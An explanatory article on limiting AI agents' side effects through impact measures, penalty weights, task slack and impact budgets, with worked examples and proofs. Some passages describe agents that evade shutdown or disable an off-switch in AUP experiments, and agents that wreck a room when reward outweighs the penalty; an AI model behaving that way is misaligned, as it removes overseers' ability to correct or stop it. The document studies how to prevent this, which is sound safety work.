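# Limiting an AI agent's side effects by penalty weight, task slack or impact budget

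## Side effects, impact measures and three ways to limit them

In artificial intelligence, a negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its task reward does not account for. The problem arises because the designer writes the reward for one task, but the agent's actions can affect much else in the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything in it that a robot might damage. If the reward omits something, the agent has no reason to preserve it, and even a tiny gain on the task can justify destroying it.

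The same difficulty arises with agents built on language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether such agents will use fuel to avoid killing animals, a harm that is not part of their task objectives. This leaves less fuel for the task, and most work on side effects involves some trade-off of this kind. The designer needs a numerical measure of the harm or disturbance and a rule for how much task performance to give up to reduce it. The rule may apply a penalty weight to impact, allow a fixed loss of performance, or cap impact.

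### The agent's decision problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Each state records where the robot is on a grid, whether it is pushing the box, and what kind of surface is under it. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, so the model can include a wheel that sometimes slips. The reward assigns a number to each action in each state, and here it reflects the one unit of time that every action takes.

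A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A randomised policy gives probabilities over actions instead. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each can expect to collect, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The task value of a policy π is then

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define value in this way and average over possible starting states as well. With γ at 0.95, the figure that Saisubramanian and colleagues use, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of the same reward now. With γ at 1 and a task that ends, the task value is simply the expected total reward. The symbol V* stands for the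 highest task value that any policy can reach.

### Dirt on the rug

In the box-pushing problem, a rug lies on the shortest route. The designer considered travel time but overlooked the rug, so the optimal policy for the given reward pushes the box straight across the rug and dirties it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans count only side effects like this one, which would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy. Accidents caused by the learning process belong to a neighbouring field, safe exploration.

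A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task with no chance of causing it. If the rug fills the only doorway, some dirt is unavoidable, and the robot can at best dirty less of the rug. Even an avoidable side effect may be worth accepting. Saisubramanian and colleagues remark that the user may prefer some dirt if going round the rug takes ten times as long. They limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. This restriction matters because trading harm against time is a poor way to handle an injury.

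### Known harms and general impact

One way to set a penalty for side effects is to ask people. Saisubramanian and colleagues have a person approve or reject the robot's actions, correct them, or demonstrate an acceptable way to do the job. A statistical model then extends these judgements to situations nobody has commented on. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) sorts actions into harmless, mildly harmful and severely harmful, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. It counts breaking a vase as mildly harmful on a carpet and severely harmful on a hard surface. A penalty learned this way reflects what people object to, but it covers only harms that the feedback revealed and others that resemble them.

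An impact measure is meant for harms that nobody has thought of. It measures how far the agent has changed the world from a baseline, as a stand-in for side effects. Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work, which is that the present state of affairs may already reflect human preferences, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. That is true at most on average. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose impact penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases, so a reaction that releases a little toxic waste scores better than one that releases a larger mass of oxygen.

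Every impact measure needs a baseline against which to measure change. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the side-effects literature often uses a scenario in which the agent does nothing. Using the agent's starting state seems simpler, but it makes the agent resist changes it did not cause. In a small test environment that Krakovna and colleagues built, a dish of sushi rides a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and a penalty with this baseline leads the agent to take the dish off the belt. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. An agent that has earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt can lower its penalty by putting the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore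 compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. Inaction can also be unsafe, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of an agent driving a car on a highway.

The designer must also decide how to measure the distance from the baseline, and two proposals dominate the discussion:

- Relative reachability, due to Krakovna and colleagues, compares how easily the agent could get to every possible state from where it is now with how easily it could have done so from the baseline. The measure is the average loss, and gains count as zero. Pushing a box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, therefore scores higher than pushing it aside.
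- Attainable utility preservation (AUP), due to Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. The penalty adds up, over these goals, the absolute difference between what the agent could still achieve after its action and what it could achieve after doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that evades shutdown improves its prospects on many goals.

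### The three formulations

Let D(π) be the expected total, under policy π, of the quantity the designer chooses to penalize or limit, which may be a learned penalty for known harms or a general impact measure. Choosing D and choosing a rule for trading it against V are separate decisions. Work on impact measures has mostly used a weight, and Saisubramanian and colleagues pair a learned penalty with a slack, but the mathematics does not require either pairing. Anand and Saisubramanian, for example, combine a learned penalty with the task reward by fixed weights.

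The three rules are:

- Penalty weight: maximise V(π) − λD(π).
- Slack: minimise D(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ.
- Impact budget: maximise V(π) subject to D(π) ≤ b.

The penalty weight λ is how much task reward the agent must gain to justify one more unit of impact. In practice the designer subtracts the penalty at each step, so the agent receives r − λd, where d is the deviation from the baseline at that step. If r and d are discounted at the same rate, the expected sum of r − λd equals the expected sum of r minus λ times the expected sum of d, which is the formula above. Krakovna and colleagues write β instead of λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but calibrates λ while the system runs instead of fixing it in advance.

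The slack δ is the largest loss of task value, measured from the optimum, that the designer allows in order to reduce side effects. It comes from work on lexicographic order, which ranks options by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened this order so that the second objective can also decide between options that are nearly tied on the first. In one of their examples, a driver prioritizes travel time but accepts a somewhat slower route if the car can drive itself for more of the way. When δ is zero, the order is strict again, and side effects matter only in choosing among policies that are equally good at the task.

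The impact budget b is an upper limit on the total impact a policy may have. Amodei and colleagues suggested a limited "budget" of impact in 2016 but gave no formula. The formula comes from the constrained MDP, a model in which an agent optimises one expected total while keeping others within limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats this model as the foundation of safe reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error under safety requirements. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy is feasible if its expected cumulative cost does not exceed a threshold, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Replacing cost with impact gives the third rule. The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run may exceed it.

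Task slack is measured down from V*, the best achievable task performance, while an impact budget is measured up from a baseline, which is often inaction. A designer can therefore set a slack without knowing in advance how well the agent can do the task, whereas a budget is an absolute figure. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that, for agents that put safety first, a lexicographic method requires no prior knowledge of how much safety the environment permits, and that it generally produces different policies from a method that puts a fixed limit on the second reward.

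### Units and rescaling

Task reward and impact are rarely measured in the same units. In the rug example, Saisubramanian and colleagues note that task reward may be measured by the time taken to push the box and impact by the cost of cleaning the rug. The slack is then in minutes, the budget in dollars, and the weight λ in minutes per dollar. Lindner and colleagues observe that λ must generally convert between the units as well as express how much the designer cares about impact.

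The units determine which parameters the designer must reset after a change of scale. For a positive number k:

| Rule | Parameter | Unit | Reward × k | Impact × k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | λ | reward per unit of impact | multiply λ by k | divide λ by k |
| Slack | δ | reward | multiply δ by k | leave δ alone |
| Impact budget | b | impact | leave b alone | multiply b by k |

If the designer measures time in seconds instead of minutes, every task value grows by a factor of 60. The weight and the slack must grow by the same factor, while the budget stays the same. If the designer measures the cleaning cost in cents instead of dollars, the budget must be multiplied by 100 and the weight divided by 100, while the slack stays the same.

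The scale of a reward is arbitrary. Turner and colleagues recall the standard result that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the optimal policy. A designer can therefore rescale the task reward without affecting an agent that has no penalty, but if there is a penalty, rescaling changes how heavily a given penalty weight λ counts against the task reward. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by a scaling term that cancels out the size of the auxiliary rewards but not the size of the task reward, so λ still has to be adjusted when the task reward is rescaled.

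A slack can also be a percentage. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone willing to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time. A percentage slack does not need adjusting when the units change from minutes to seconds, but it does depend on where zero lies. If the optimum is 100 and the designer adds a flat bonus of 1,000 to every policy's value, a 20% allowance grows from 20 to 220 even though the task has not changed.

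### Four plans for one box

A small example helps compare the rules. A robot can push its box straight over the rug, cut across a corner, go around the rug, or stay where it is. The figures are illustrative, with task value in points of reward and impact in separate units.

| Plan | Task value V | Impact D |
|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 100 | 10 |
| Corner of the rug | 94 | 8 |
| Detour | 85 | 2 |
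| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The optimum V* is 100. Doing nothing has an impact of zero because inaction is the baseline. The detour keeps the rug clean but still has an impact of 2, because moving the box changes the room. A learned penalty for dirt alone would be zero for the detour.

A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. All four plans are Pareto-optimal when compared only with each other, because each step down the table lowers both the impact and the task value. A fifth plan with a task value of 90 and an impact of 9 would not be, because cutting the corner has a higher task value and a lower impact. This assumes that the robot commits to a single plan. If it can choose between plans at random, it can also achieve averages of these figures, and a plan that is Pareto-optimal among the four may not be when compared with those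 averages.

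## Subtracting a weighted penalty from the task reward

With a penalty weight, the agent still maximises a single number, so methods for solving an ordinary MDP carry over with little change. Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard method for learning each action's long-run value by trial and error, still converges with their penalised reward, even though the agent has to learn the penalty at the same time.

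### Two penalised rewards

Krakovna and colleagues build their penalty from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x, R(x; y), is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of zero. If a step leaves the agent in state s and the baseline state is s′, the agent receives

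r − β · (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where the sum runs over all |S| states of the environment and β is the penalty weight. A simpler penalty would look only at how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. That penalty hits its maximum with the first irreversible action, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Averaging over all states restores the difference.

For AUP, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could still collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

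Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and the agent receives R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The scaling term turns the penalty into a proportion. Suppose the agent could collect 6 and 4 on two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, but 3 and 5 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 6 + 4 = 10, so the action reduces the task reward by 0.4λ.

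In most of Turner and colleagues' small grid test environments, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No auxiliary goal can earn anything after that, so the penalty equals the scale and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never goes to the goal. With λ at 0.67, an agent planning with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five test environments. At small values of λ, agents again pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. The scaling therefore sets an upper limit on useful values of λ in these environments, but the designer still has to find the lower limit.

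*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to large, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells of a grid live or die. With one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

### Why a weight instead of a prohibition

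Safety requirements are often written as constraints. Krakovna and colleagues accept that a constraint works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but they find constraints "too inflexible" as a general guard against side effects. If the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can't break an egg, so it can't make an omelette however large the reward. With a weighted penalty instead, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the agent still has reason not to walk into a vase just to save a moment.

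Suppose the eggs and the vase each count as one unit of impact, the omelette is worth 50 points, and the shortcut through the vase is worth 2. Any λ between 2 and 50 makes the agent break the eggs but not the vase. But the agent distinguishes a necessary effect from an unnecessary one only by the size of the reward. If speed mattered so much that the shortcut was worth 60, no λ would both allow the omelette and save the vase, and at λ = 55 the agent would break the vase and not make the omelette.

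The argument is also against an absolute ban on side effects. A limit that allowed some side effects would also let the agent complete its task, provided the designer knew where to set the limit.

### Which plan the robot picks

In the rug example, each plan's score is its task value minus λ times its impact:

| Plan | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 1.875 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 100 − 10λ | 90 | 81.25 | 0 | −400 |
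| Corner of the rug | 94 − 8λ | 86 | 79 | 14 | −306 |
| Detour | 85 − 2λ | 83 | 81.25 | 65 | −15 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The straight route and the detour tie when 100 − 10λ = 85 − 2λ, which gives λ = 1.875. The detour and doing nothing tie when 85 = 2λ, which gives λ = 42.5. So the robot drives straight over the rug when λ is below 1.875, takes the detour when λ is between 1.875 and 42.5, and does nothing when λ is higher.

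The agent never chooses Corner, whatever the weight λ, even though Corner is Pareto-optimal among the four plans. Corner beats Straight only when λ is above 3 and beats Detour only when λ is below 1.5, so at least one of the two always scores higher than Corner.

The robot never chooses Corner because the first reduction in impact gives up more points per unit than the second. Moving from Straight to Corner reduces impact by 2 units and loses 6 points, or 3 points per unit. Moving from Corner to Detour reduces impact by another 6 units and loses 9 points, or 1.5 points per unit. A penalty weight high enough to make the robot give up 3 points per unit will also make it give up 1.5, so it goes on to Detour. A weighted sum can select an intermediate plan only if each further reduction in impact loses at least as many points per unit as the one before.

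A graph of task value against impact also shows that no λ gives Corner the highest score. For a given λ, points with equal scores lie on a straight line of slope λ, and higher lines have higher scores. Corner lies below the segment that joins Straight and Detour, so at least one of those two plans is always on a higher line. At Corner's impact of 8, the segment has a task value of 96.25, which is 2.25 more than Corner's.

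A robot that may choose at random can reach that point by going straight with probability 3/4 and taking the detour otherwise. Corner is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so the weighted sum correctly excludes it. Excluding Corner is a loss only if the robot must commit to one plan, for instance because the rug's owner cares about the result of each run and not just the average over many. Allowing random choice still doesn't make the weight a finer control, because at λ = 1.875 the robot is indifferent among all mixtures of Straight and Detour, and at any other weight it never mixes them.

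### What a positive weight guarantees

Any policy that maximises V − λD for a positive λ is Pareto-optimal. If another policy did better on one objective and no worse on the other, it would have a higher score, so the first policy would not be a maximum. Pareto-optimality is not guaranteed at λ = 0, because the agent then has no reason to avoid side effects, even those that gain it nothing.

Raising λ also never raises impact. Let π₁ be the best policy at weight λ₁ and π₂ the best at a larger weight λ₂. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

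V(π₁) − λ₁D(π₁) ≥ V(π₂) − λ₁D(π₂)

V(π₂) − λ₂D(π₂) ≥ V(π₁) − λ₂D(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the task values and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(D(π₁) − D(π₂)) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, π₂ can't have more impact than π₁. The first line then shows that π₂ can't have a higher task value either. Both guarantees assume that the agent finds the true optimum, which an agent that learns by trial and error may not do.

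Neither guarantee limits how much task value the designer may lose or how much impact the robot may have. In the rug example, raising λ from just below 1.875 to just above it reduces task value by 15 points, and raising it past 42.5 removes the remaining 85. A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact. Suppose the robot discovers a plan that earns 1,000 points but wrecks the room, with an impact of 100. At λ = 5 that plan scores 500 and the detour scores 75, so the robot wrecks the room.

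Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the same objective as u − μR. For this reason, they want u to be bounded, with a value close to the bound being not too hard to reach. A bound on the reward limits impact, but loosely. Because doing nothing scores zero, the best plan must score at least zero, so its impact is at most its task value divided by λ. If no plan can earn more than 100 points, a weight of 2 caps impact at 50, which is five times the impact of driving straight over the rug. Lowering the cap to 2 would require a weight of 50, and at that weight the robot does not move.

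### The weight as a belief about the reward

Turner and colleagues suggest that, loosely speaking, λ reflects how misspecified the designer believes the task reward may be. A designer who is sure the reward covers everything important can set λ to zero, while one with doubts wants the agent to stay able to pursue other goals, because the correct goal may be among them.

This interpretation works only when the scale of the task reward is fixed, because changing the reward's units changes λ but not how much anyone doubts the reward.

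*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a penalty weight from explicit assumptions. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At each step, the designer reveals the true one with fixed probability p, and the agent pursues it from then on. Until then, an optimal agent maximises expected reward minus a weighted penalty. The penalty is the average loss, across the possible reward functions, in how much reward the agent could achieve compared with following a baseline policy such as inaction, and its weight is p/(1 − p). The agent also discounts the future more steeply, at (1 − p)γ instead of γ.

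The weight is therefore the odds that the correction comes at a given step. With p at 1% it is about 0.01, and with p at 50% it is 1. The penalty is already an amount of reward, so no unit conversion is needed. But this weight depends on how soon the designer will correct the agent, while uncertainty about what the reward should be enters separately, through the probability distribution. The formula also rewards the agent for becoming more able to achieve the possible goals, whereas AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The three researchers therefore claim only that their result helps explain the role of λ, and they do not derive AUP from it.

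### Finding a useful weight

In practice, designers mostly find λ by trying values. Krakovna and colleagues tested eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that scored best on a function that reflected the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. In the rug example, three of these weights would produce the straight route, three the detour and two inaction. A designer outside the laboratory has no such function, and anyone who could write one could give it to the agent as its reward.

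Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, set the weight by a rule that needs less information. Their agent earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, and the weight reflects how important those tasks are relative to the current one. They choose the highest weight at which the agent still completes the current task. In the rug example, that would be just under 42.5, and the robot would take the detour.

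Lindner and colleagues argue that starting with a high λ and lowering it is not reliable, even though the agent's first failures should be failures to act. They cite a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. If the designer lowers λ in fixed steps, one step may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

This can happen in the rug example if we leave out the corner plan and the impact measure counts the movement of the box so heavily that the detour scores 8.4 instead of 2. The robot then takes the detour only for weights between about 9.4 and 10.1. A designer who starts at 50 and lowers the weight in steps of 3 reaches 11, where the robot stands still, and then 8, where it drives over the rug. If the detour's impact were 8.5, the range would shrink to the single weight of 10, at which all three plans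 tie. In the original example, the same steps would have found the detour at 41.

Lindner and colleagues describe chaotic environments, where the range of workable weights is likely to be narrow. Small disturbances grow, so even an ordinary movement can leave the world far from the baseline. A high weight then stops the agent from doing anything. A weight low enough to let it move may also be too low to prevent real damage, if the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. An agent that predicts consequences more accurately has a stronger incentive to do nothing, because it foresees more of these changes.

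Lindner and colleagues also mention that λ can be interpreted in theory as the strength of a Bayesian prior or as the Lagrange multiplier for a constraint. The designer must specify the prior or the constraint before either interpretation gives a value for λ.

### The chemical plant

In the chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues, which penalizes the mass of waste, no positive penalty weight makes the plant prefer a harmless reaction that produces more waste than a toxic one. Suppose that the plant must either shut down or run one of two reactions, each yielding output worth 100 points. One releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases five tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ points per tonne, the toxic reaction scores 100 − λ and the harmless one scores only 100 − 5λ. The plant therefore runs the toxic reaction when λ is below 100 and shuts down when λ is above 100.

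The other two rules do no better than weights here. With a slack of less than 100 points, the plant must keep running, so the agent minimises waste by choosing the toxic reaction. With an impact budget of between one and five tonnes, the toxic reaction is the only productive option allowed. A budget of five tonnes or more allows both reactions and gives the agent no reason to prefer the oxygen.

The fault therefore lies in the measure. When impact is measured by mass of waste, the harmless reaction is not Pareto-optimal, because it has the same output as the toxic one and more impact. If the measure counted only toxic waste, any positive weight would select the harmless reaction. The corner plan, by contrast, had a fair score, and the weighted sum still could not select it. Lindner and colleagues also treat the plant as a measurement problem, and they propose a measure that accounts for whether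 an effect is good, bad or neutral. How to specify such values in general is, in their view, still an open question.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats a more extreme example of the same fault, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human would have a trivial impact by comparison.

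Experiments also show that a better measure of side effects can succeed where changing the weight does not. In one environment used by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has to move a box out of its way and can push it either aside or into a corner, where it gets stuck. Neither push is reversible, so the simpler penalty, which measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline, is at its maximum for both. With that penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner even at the best of the eight weights tested. With relative reachability, it performed nearly optimally.

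Turner and colleagues' AUP experiments had a similar problem with an off-switch that the agent could disable. The model-free version of AUP compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step. The agent could still disable the switch after that step, so the penalty left out most of the effect. In a simplified case where the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, this penalty is 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, a weight at which it would never finish any task that ends at a goal. The planning version simulated nine steps of inaction and left the switch alone with λ at 0.67.

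## Minimising side effects within a slack on task performance

A designer who can't find a good penalty weight can instead rank task performance above avoiding side effects. The agent then chooses the policy with the smallest side effects from those that perform well enough on the task. The designer doesn't have to decide how much task reward to give up for a given reduction in impact, but does have to set the minimum acceptable task performance.

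### Strict priority for the task

The strictest version sets δ to zero, so the agent minimises side effects only among the optimal policies, for which V(π) = V*.

The tie-break matters when many policies are equally good at the task. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice and slips sideways on one move in five. A standard planning tool found a policy with the highest possible chance of reaching the target, but it took 345 steps on average. Other policies with the same chance averaged 34.

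When several ways of doing a task tie on performance, the agent can also avoid a side effect without doing the task any worse. Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a square three columns to the right and three rows up. There are 20 shortest routes. A vase one column to the right and one row up from the start stands on 12 of them, and a strict order makes the robot take one of the other 8.

This protection fails if the routes past the vase become even a hundredth of a second faster than the rest, because the tie disappears and the robot breaks the vase. Under a strict order, even a tiny gain in task value outweighs a side effect of any size. In the rug example, Straight is the only plan worth 100 points, so the robot drives over the rug, and it would do so even if the detour were worth 99.99.

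Reversing the order to put impact strictly first doesn't help here, because doing nothing has the lowest impact of the four plans and the robot would never move the box. Wray and colleagues consider a strict order too rigid for many problems. In their example, safety comes first, so the agent must refuse even a minimal risk that would save a great deal of money.

### The lexicographic MDP

Slack, which loosens this order, is part of Wray and colleagues' model, the lexicographic MDP (LMDP). The model has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, plus three further parts:

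- a list of reward functions R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ, one for each objective;
- a slack δᵢ ≥ 0 for each objective, measured from that objective's own optimum;
- an order of priority, which may differ from one group of states to another.

The last part lets a car rank its objectives differently depending on whether its driver is attentive or tired. The car puts travel time first when the driver is attentive, but gives priority to roads on which it can drive itself, with no slack, when the driver is tired.

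The side-effect problem needs only two objectives and a single ordering of them. The first objective is to maximise the task reward, and the second is to minimise the side-effect penalty. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein set up the problem this way for their learned penalty.

Other researchers have extended the model. Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* applies slack to agents that cannot fully observe the state they are in. Wray's *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019) replaces the single ranking with a network of priorities, again with a slack for each objective. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian's *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the context determine both the order of the objectives and the reward functions.

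### The four plans under a slack

In the rug example V* is 100, so a slack of δ rules out every plan worth less than 100 − δ. The robot then takes the plan with the lowest impact among those that remain:

| Slack δ | Plans within the slack | Choice | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Straight | Straight | 10 |
| 6 to just under 15 | Straight, Corner | Corner | 8 |
| 15 to just under 100 | Straight, Corner, Detour | Detour | 2 |
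| 100 or more | All four | Nothing | 0 |

A slack can therefore select Corner, which no penalty weight could. The slack rule depends only on whether a plan is within the limit, not on how many points are lost for each reduction in impact. This means it can select an intermediate plan even when the next reduction would lose fewer points per unit of impact.

Wray and colleagues prove a related result about priority orders that change between states. Their example has four states, and the agent can stay or leave in each. A weighted sum makes the agent stay in both of the first two states only if the weight on the first reward is exactly 1/3, and in both of the other two only if it is exactly 2/3. The LMDP's policy is to stay in all four, which no single weight can reproduce. Every slack is zero, so the difference comes entirely from the changing priorities.

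If the robot may choose between plans at random, it can do better than Corner on average. At a slack of 10, it can take the detour with probability 2/3 and go straight otherwise. Its expected task value is then exactly 90, and its expected impact is about 4.7 instead of 8. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein give a minimal example of this in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. The first path to the goal costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the second path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that has to pick one path must take the first, at a cost of 1 on the second objective. Taking the second path 30% of the time lowers that cost to 0.7.

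Randomising can also produce behaviour the designer did not intend. At a slack of 50, the policy with the lowest expected impact takes the detour in about 59% of runs and does nothing in the other 41%, leaving the box where it was. The average task value is still 50, which the slack permits.

### Restricting the agent's actions

With only four plans, one can compare them all. A realistic problem has far too many policies for that, so Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, works state by state. For the side-effect problem it has three stages:

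1. Solve the task alone. Value iteration, a standard method that updates an estimate of every state's value until the estimates settle, gives V*(s), the most task reward the agent can expect from state s. It also gives Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible for the task.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose loss V*(s) − Q(s, a) is at most η, where η = (1 − γ)δ.
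3. Run value iteration again to minimise side effects, using only the actions that remain.

Stage 2 is called local action restriction, because it turns a slack on the total into a limit on each step. The factor 1 − γ makes the limits add up. Let π be any policy that uses only the remaining actions, and write ℓ(s) for the loss V*(s) − Q(s, π(s)) that it incurs at state s. Both Q(s, π(s)) and the policy's own value V^π(s) begin with the same action, so they include the same immediate reward and differ only in what follows. Hence

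V*(s) − V^π(s) = ℓ(s) + γ E[ V*(s′) − V^π(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The total loss from s is the loss at this step plus the discounted total loss from the next state. Applying the equation again to s′, and then to each later state, gives

V*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[ ℓ(s₀) + γℓ(s₁) + γ²ℓ(s₂) + … ].

No term ℓ exceeds η, so the sum is at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

Wray and colleagues reach the same bound by expanding the policy's value step by step. They describe it as a worst case in which the agent gives up as much value as it is allowed to in every state. The argument applies to any state, not only the starting one, so the agent will always lose at most δ compared with the best it could still do from its current state.

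The algorithm also provably converges. With one order for all states, as in the side-effect problem, the proof requires only a discount factor below 1. If the order differs between groups of states, the proof also requires assuming that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

Wray and colleagues tested their method by planning car journeys on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and at each step an attentive driver became tired with probability 0.1. They allowed a slack of 10 seconds on the expected travel time. On a map of central Boston, the resulting policy sent an attentive driver along a fairly direct route and a tired one along a longer route that the car could drive by itself.

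The algorithm took about 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum. For the New York map, with 3,608 states, it took four and a half hours on a CPU and under nine minutes on a GPU.

### A detour that the slack should cover

The bound holds, but the restriction also excludes many policies whose total loss is well within the slack. If γ is 0.95 and the slack δ is 10, then η is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Suppose the agent could avoid a side effect by taking a single detour that loses 2 points. The algorithm would rule the detour out because 2 is more than 0.5, even though the loss is only a fifth of the slack. It permits the detour only when δ is at least 40.

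In general, a single loss of c points requires a slack of c/(1 − γ), which is 20 times the loss at γ = 0.95 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. The slack must be this large because the restriction reserves an equal allowance for every future step, and the agent cannot use those allowances early, even if it will not need them later.

The designer can set η higher than the formula requires, and Wray and colleagues note that the bound can be relaxed in practice. With η at 2, the agent may take the detour, but the guaranteed limit on its total loss rises from 10 to 40.

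The same restriction permits gradual losses more readily than sudden ones. In the rug example, suppose that γ is 0.95, that the robot commits itself to one of the three routes with its first move, and that it can also wait at the start indefinitely. Waiting for one step delays the whole reward and reduces its value to 0.95 × 100 = 95 points, a loss of 5. Corner loses 6 points at once, and Detour loses 15. While the slack is below 100, η is below 5, and the robot can only go straight. When the slack reaches 100, η reaches 5 and waiting becomes permissible. It remains permissible at every later step, so a robot that minimises impact waits for ever. As the designer raises the slack, the robot therefore switches from driving over the rug to doing nothing, and it never takes the corner or the detour.

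Without discounting, the bound can fail. If γ is 1 and there is no penalty for time, waiting one step loses nothing, because the robot can still finish the task later. Every wait then passes the test even with zero slack, and the robot may wait forever and lose all 100 points. The derivation fails because the remaining loss no longer shrinks with each step. Wray and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring γ to be below 1. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, who do not discount, found that actions that each belong to some optimal policy may make no progress towards the target when combined. They therefore modify the second objective so that looping without progress cannot be optimal.

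### Limiting the total loss directly

As Miura and colleagues report, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*, showed that the LMDP's local action restriction can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one within the slack. In the detour example, if the 2-point detour would prevent 100 units of impact, the restricted agent causes 100 units that it could have avoided within its slack. It would make the same decision if the detour prevented a million units.

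Pineda and colleagues instead solve the LMDP as a series of constrained MDPs, one for each objective. The first problem has no constraint and gives V*. The second minimises side effects while keeping the total task value at or above V* − δ. If there is a third objective, its problem constrains both of the first two. A slack is thus a constraint whose level the agent computes itself, and like other constraints it has a corresponding weight, or Lagrange multiplier.

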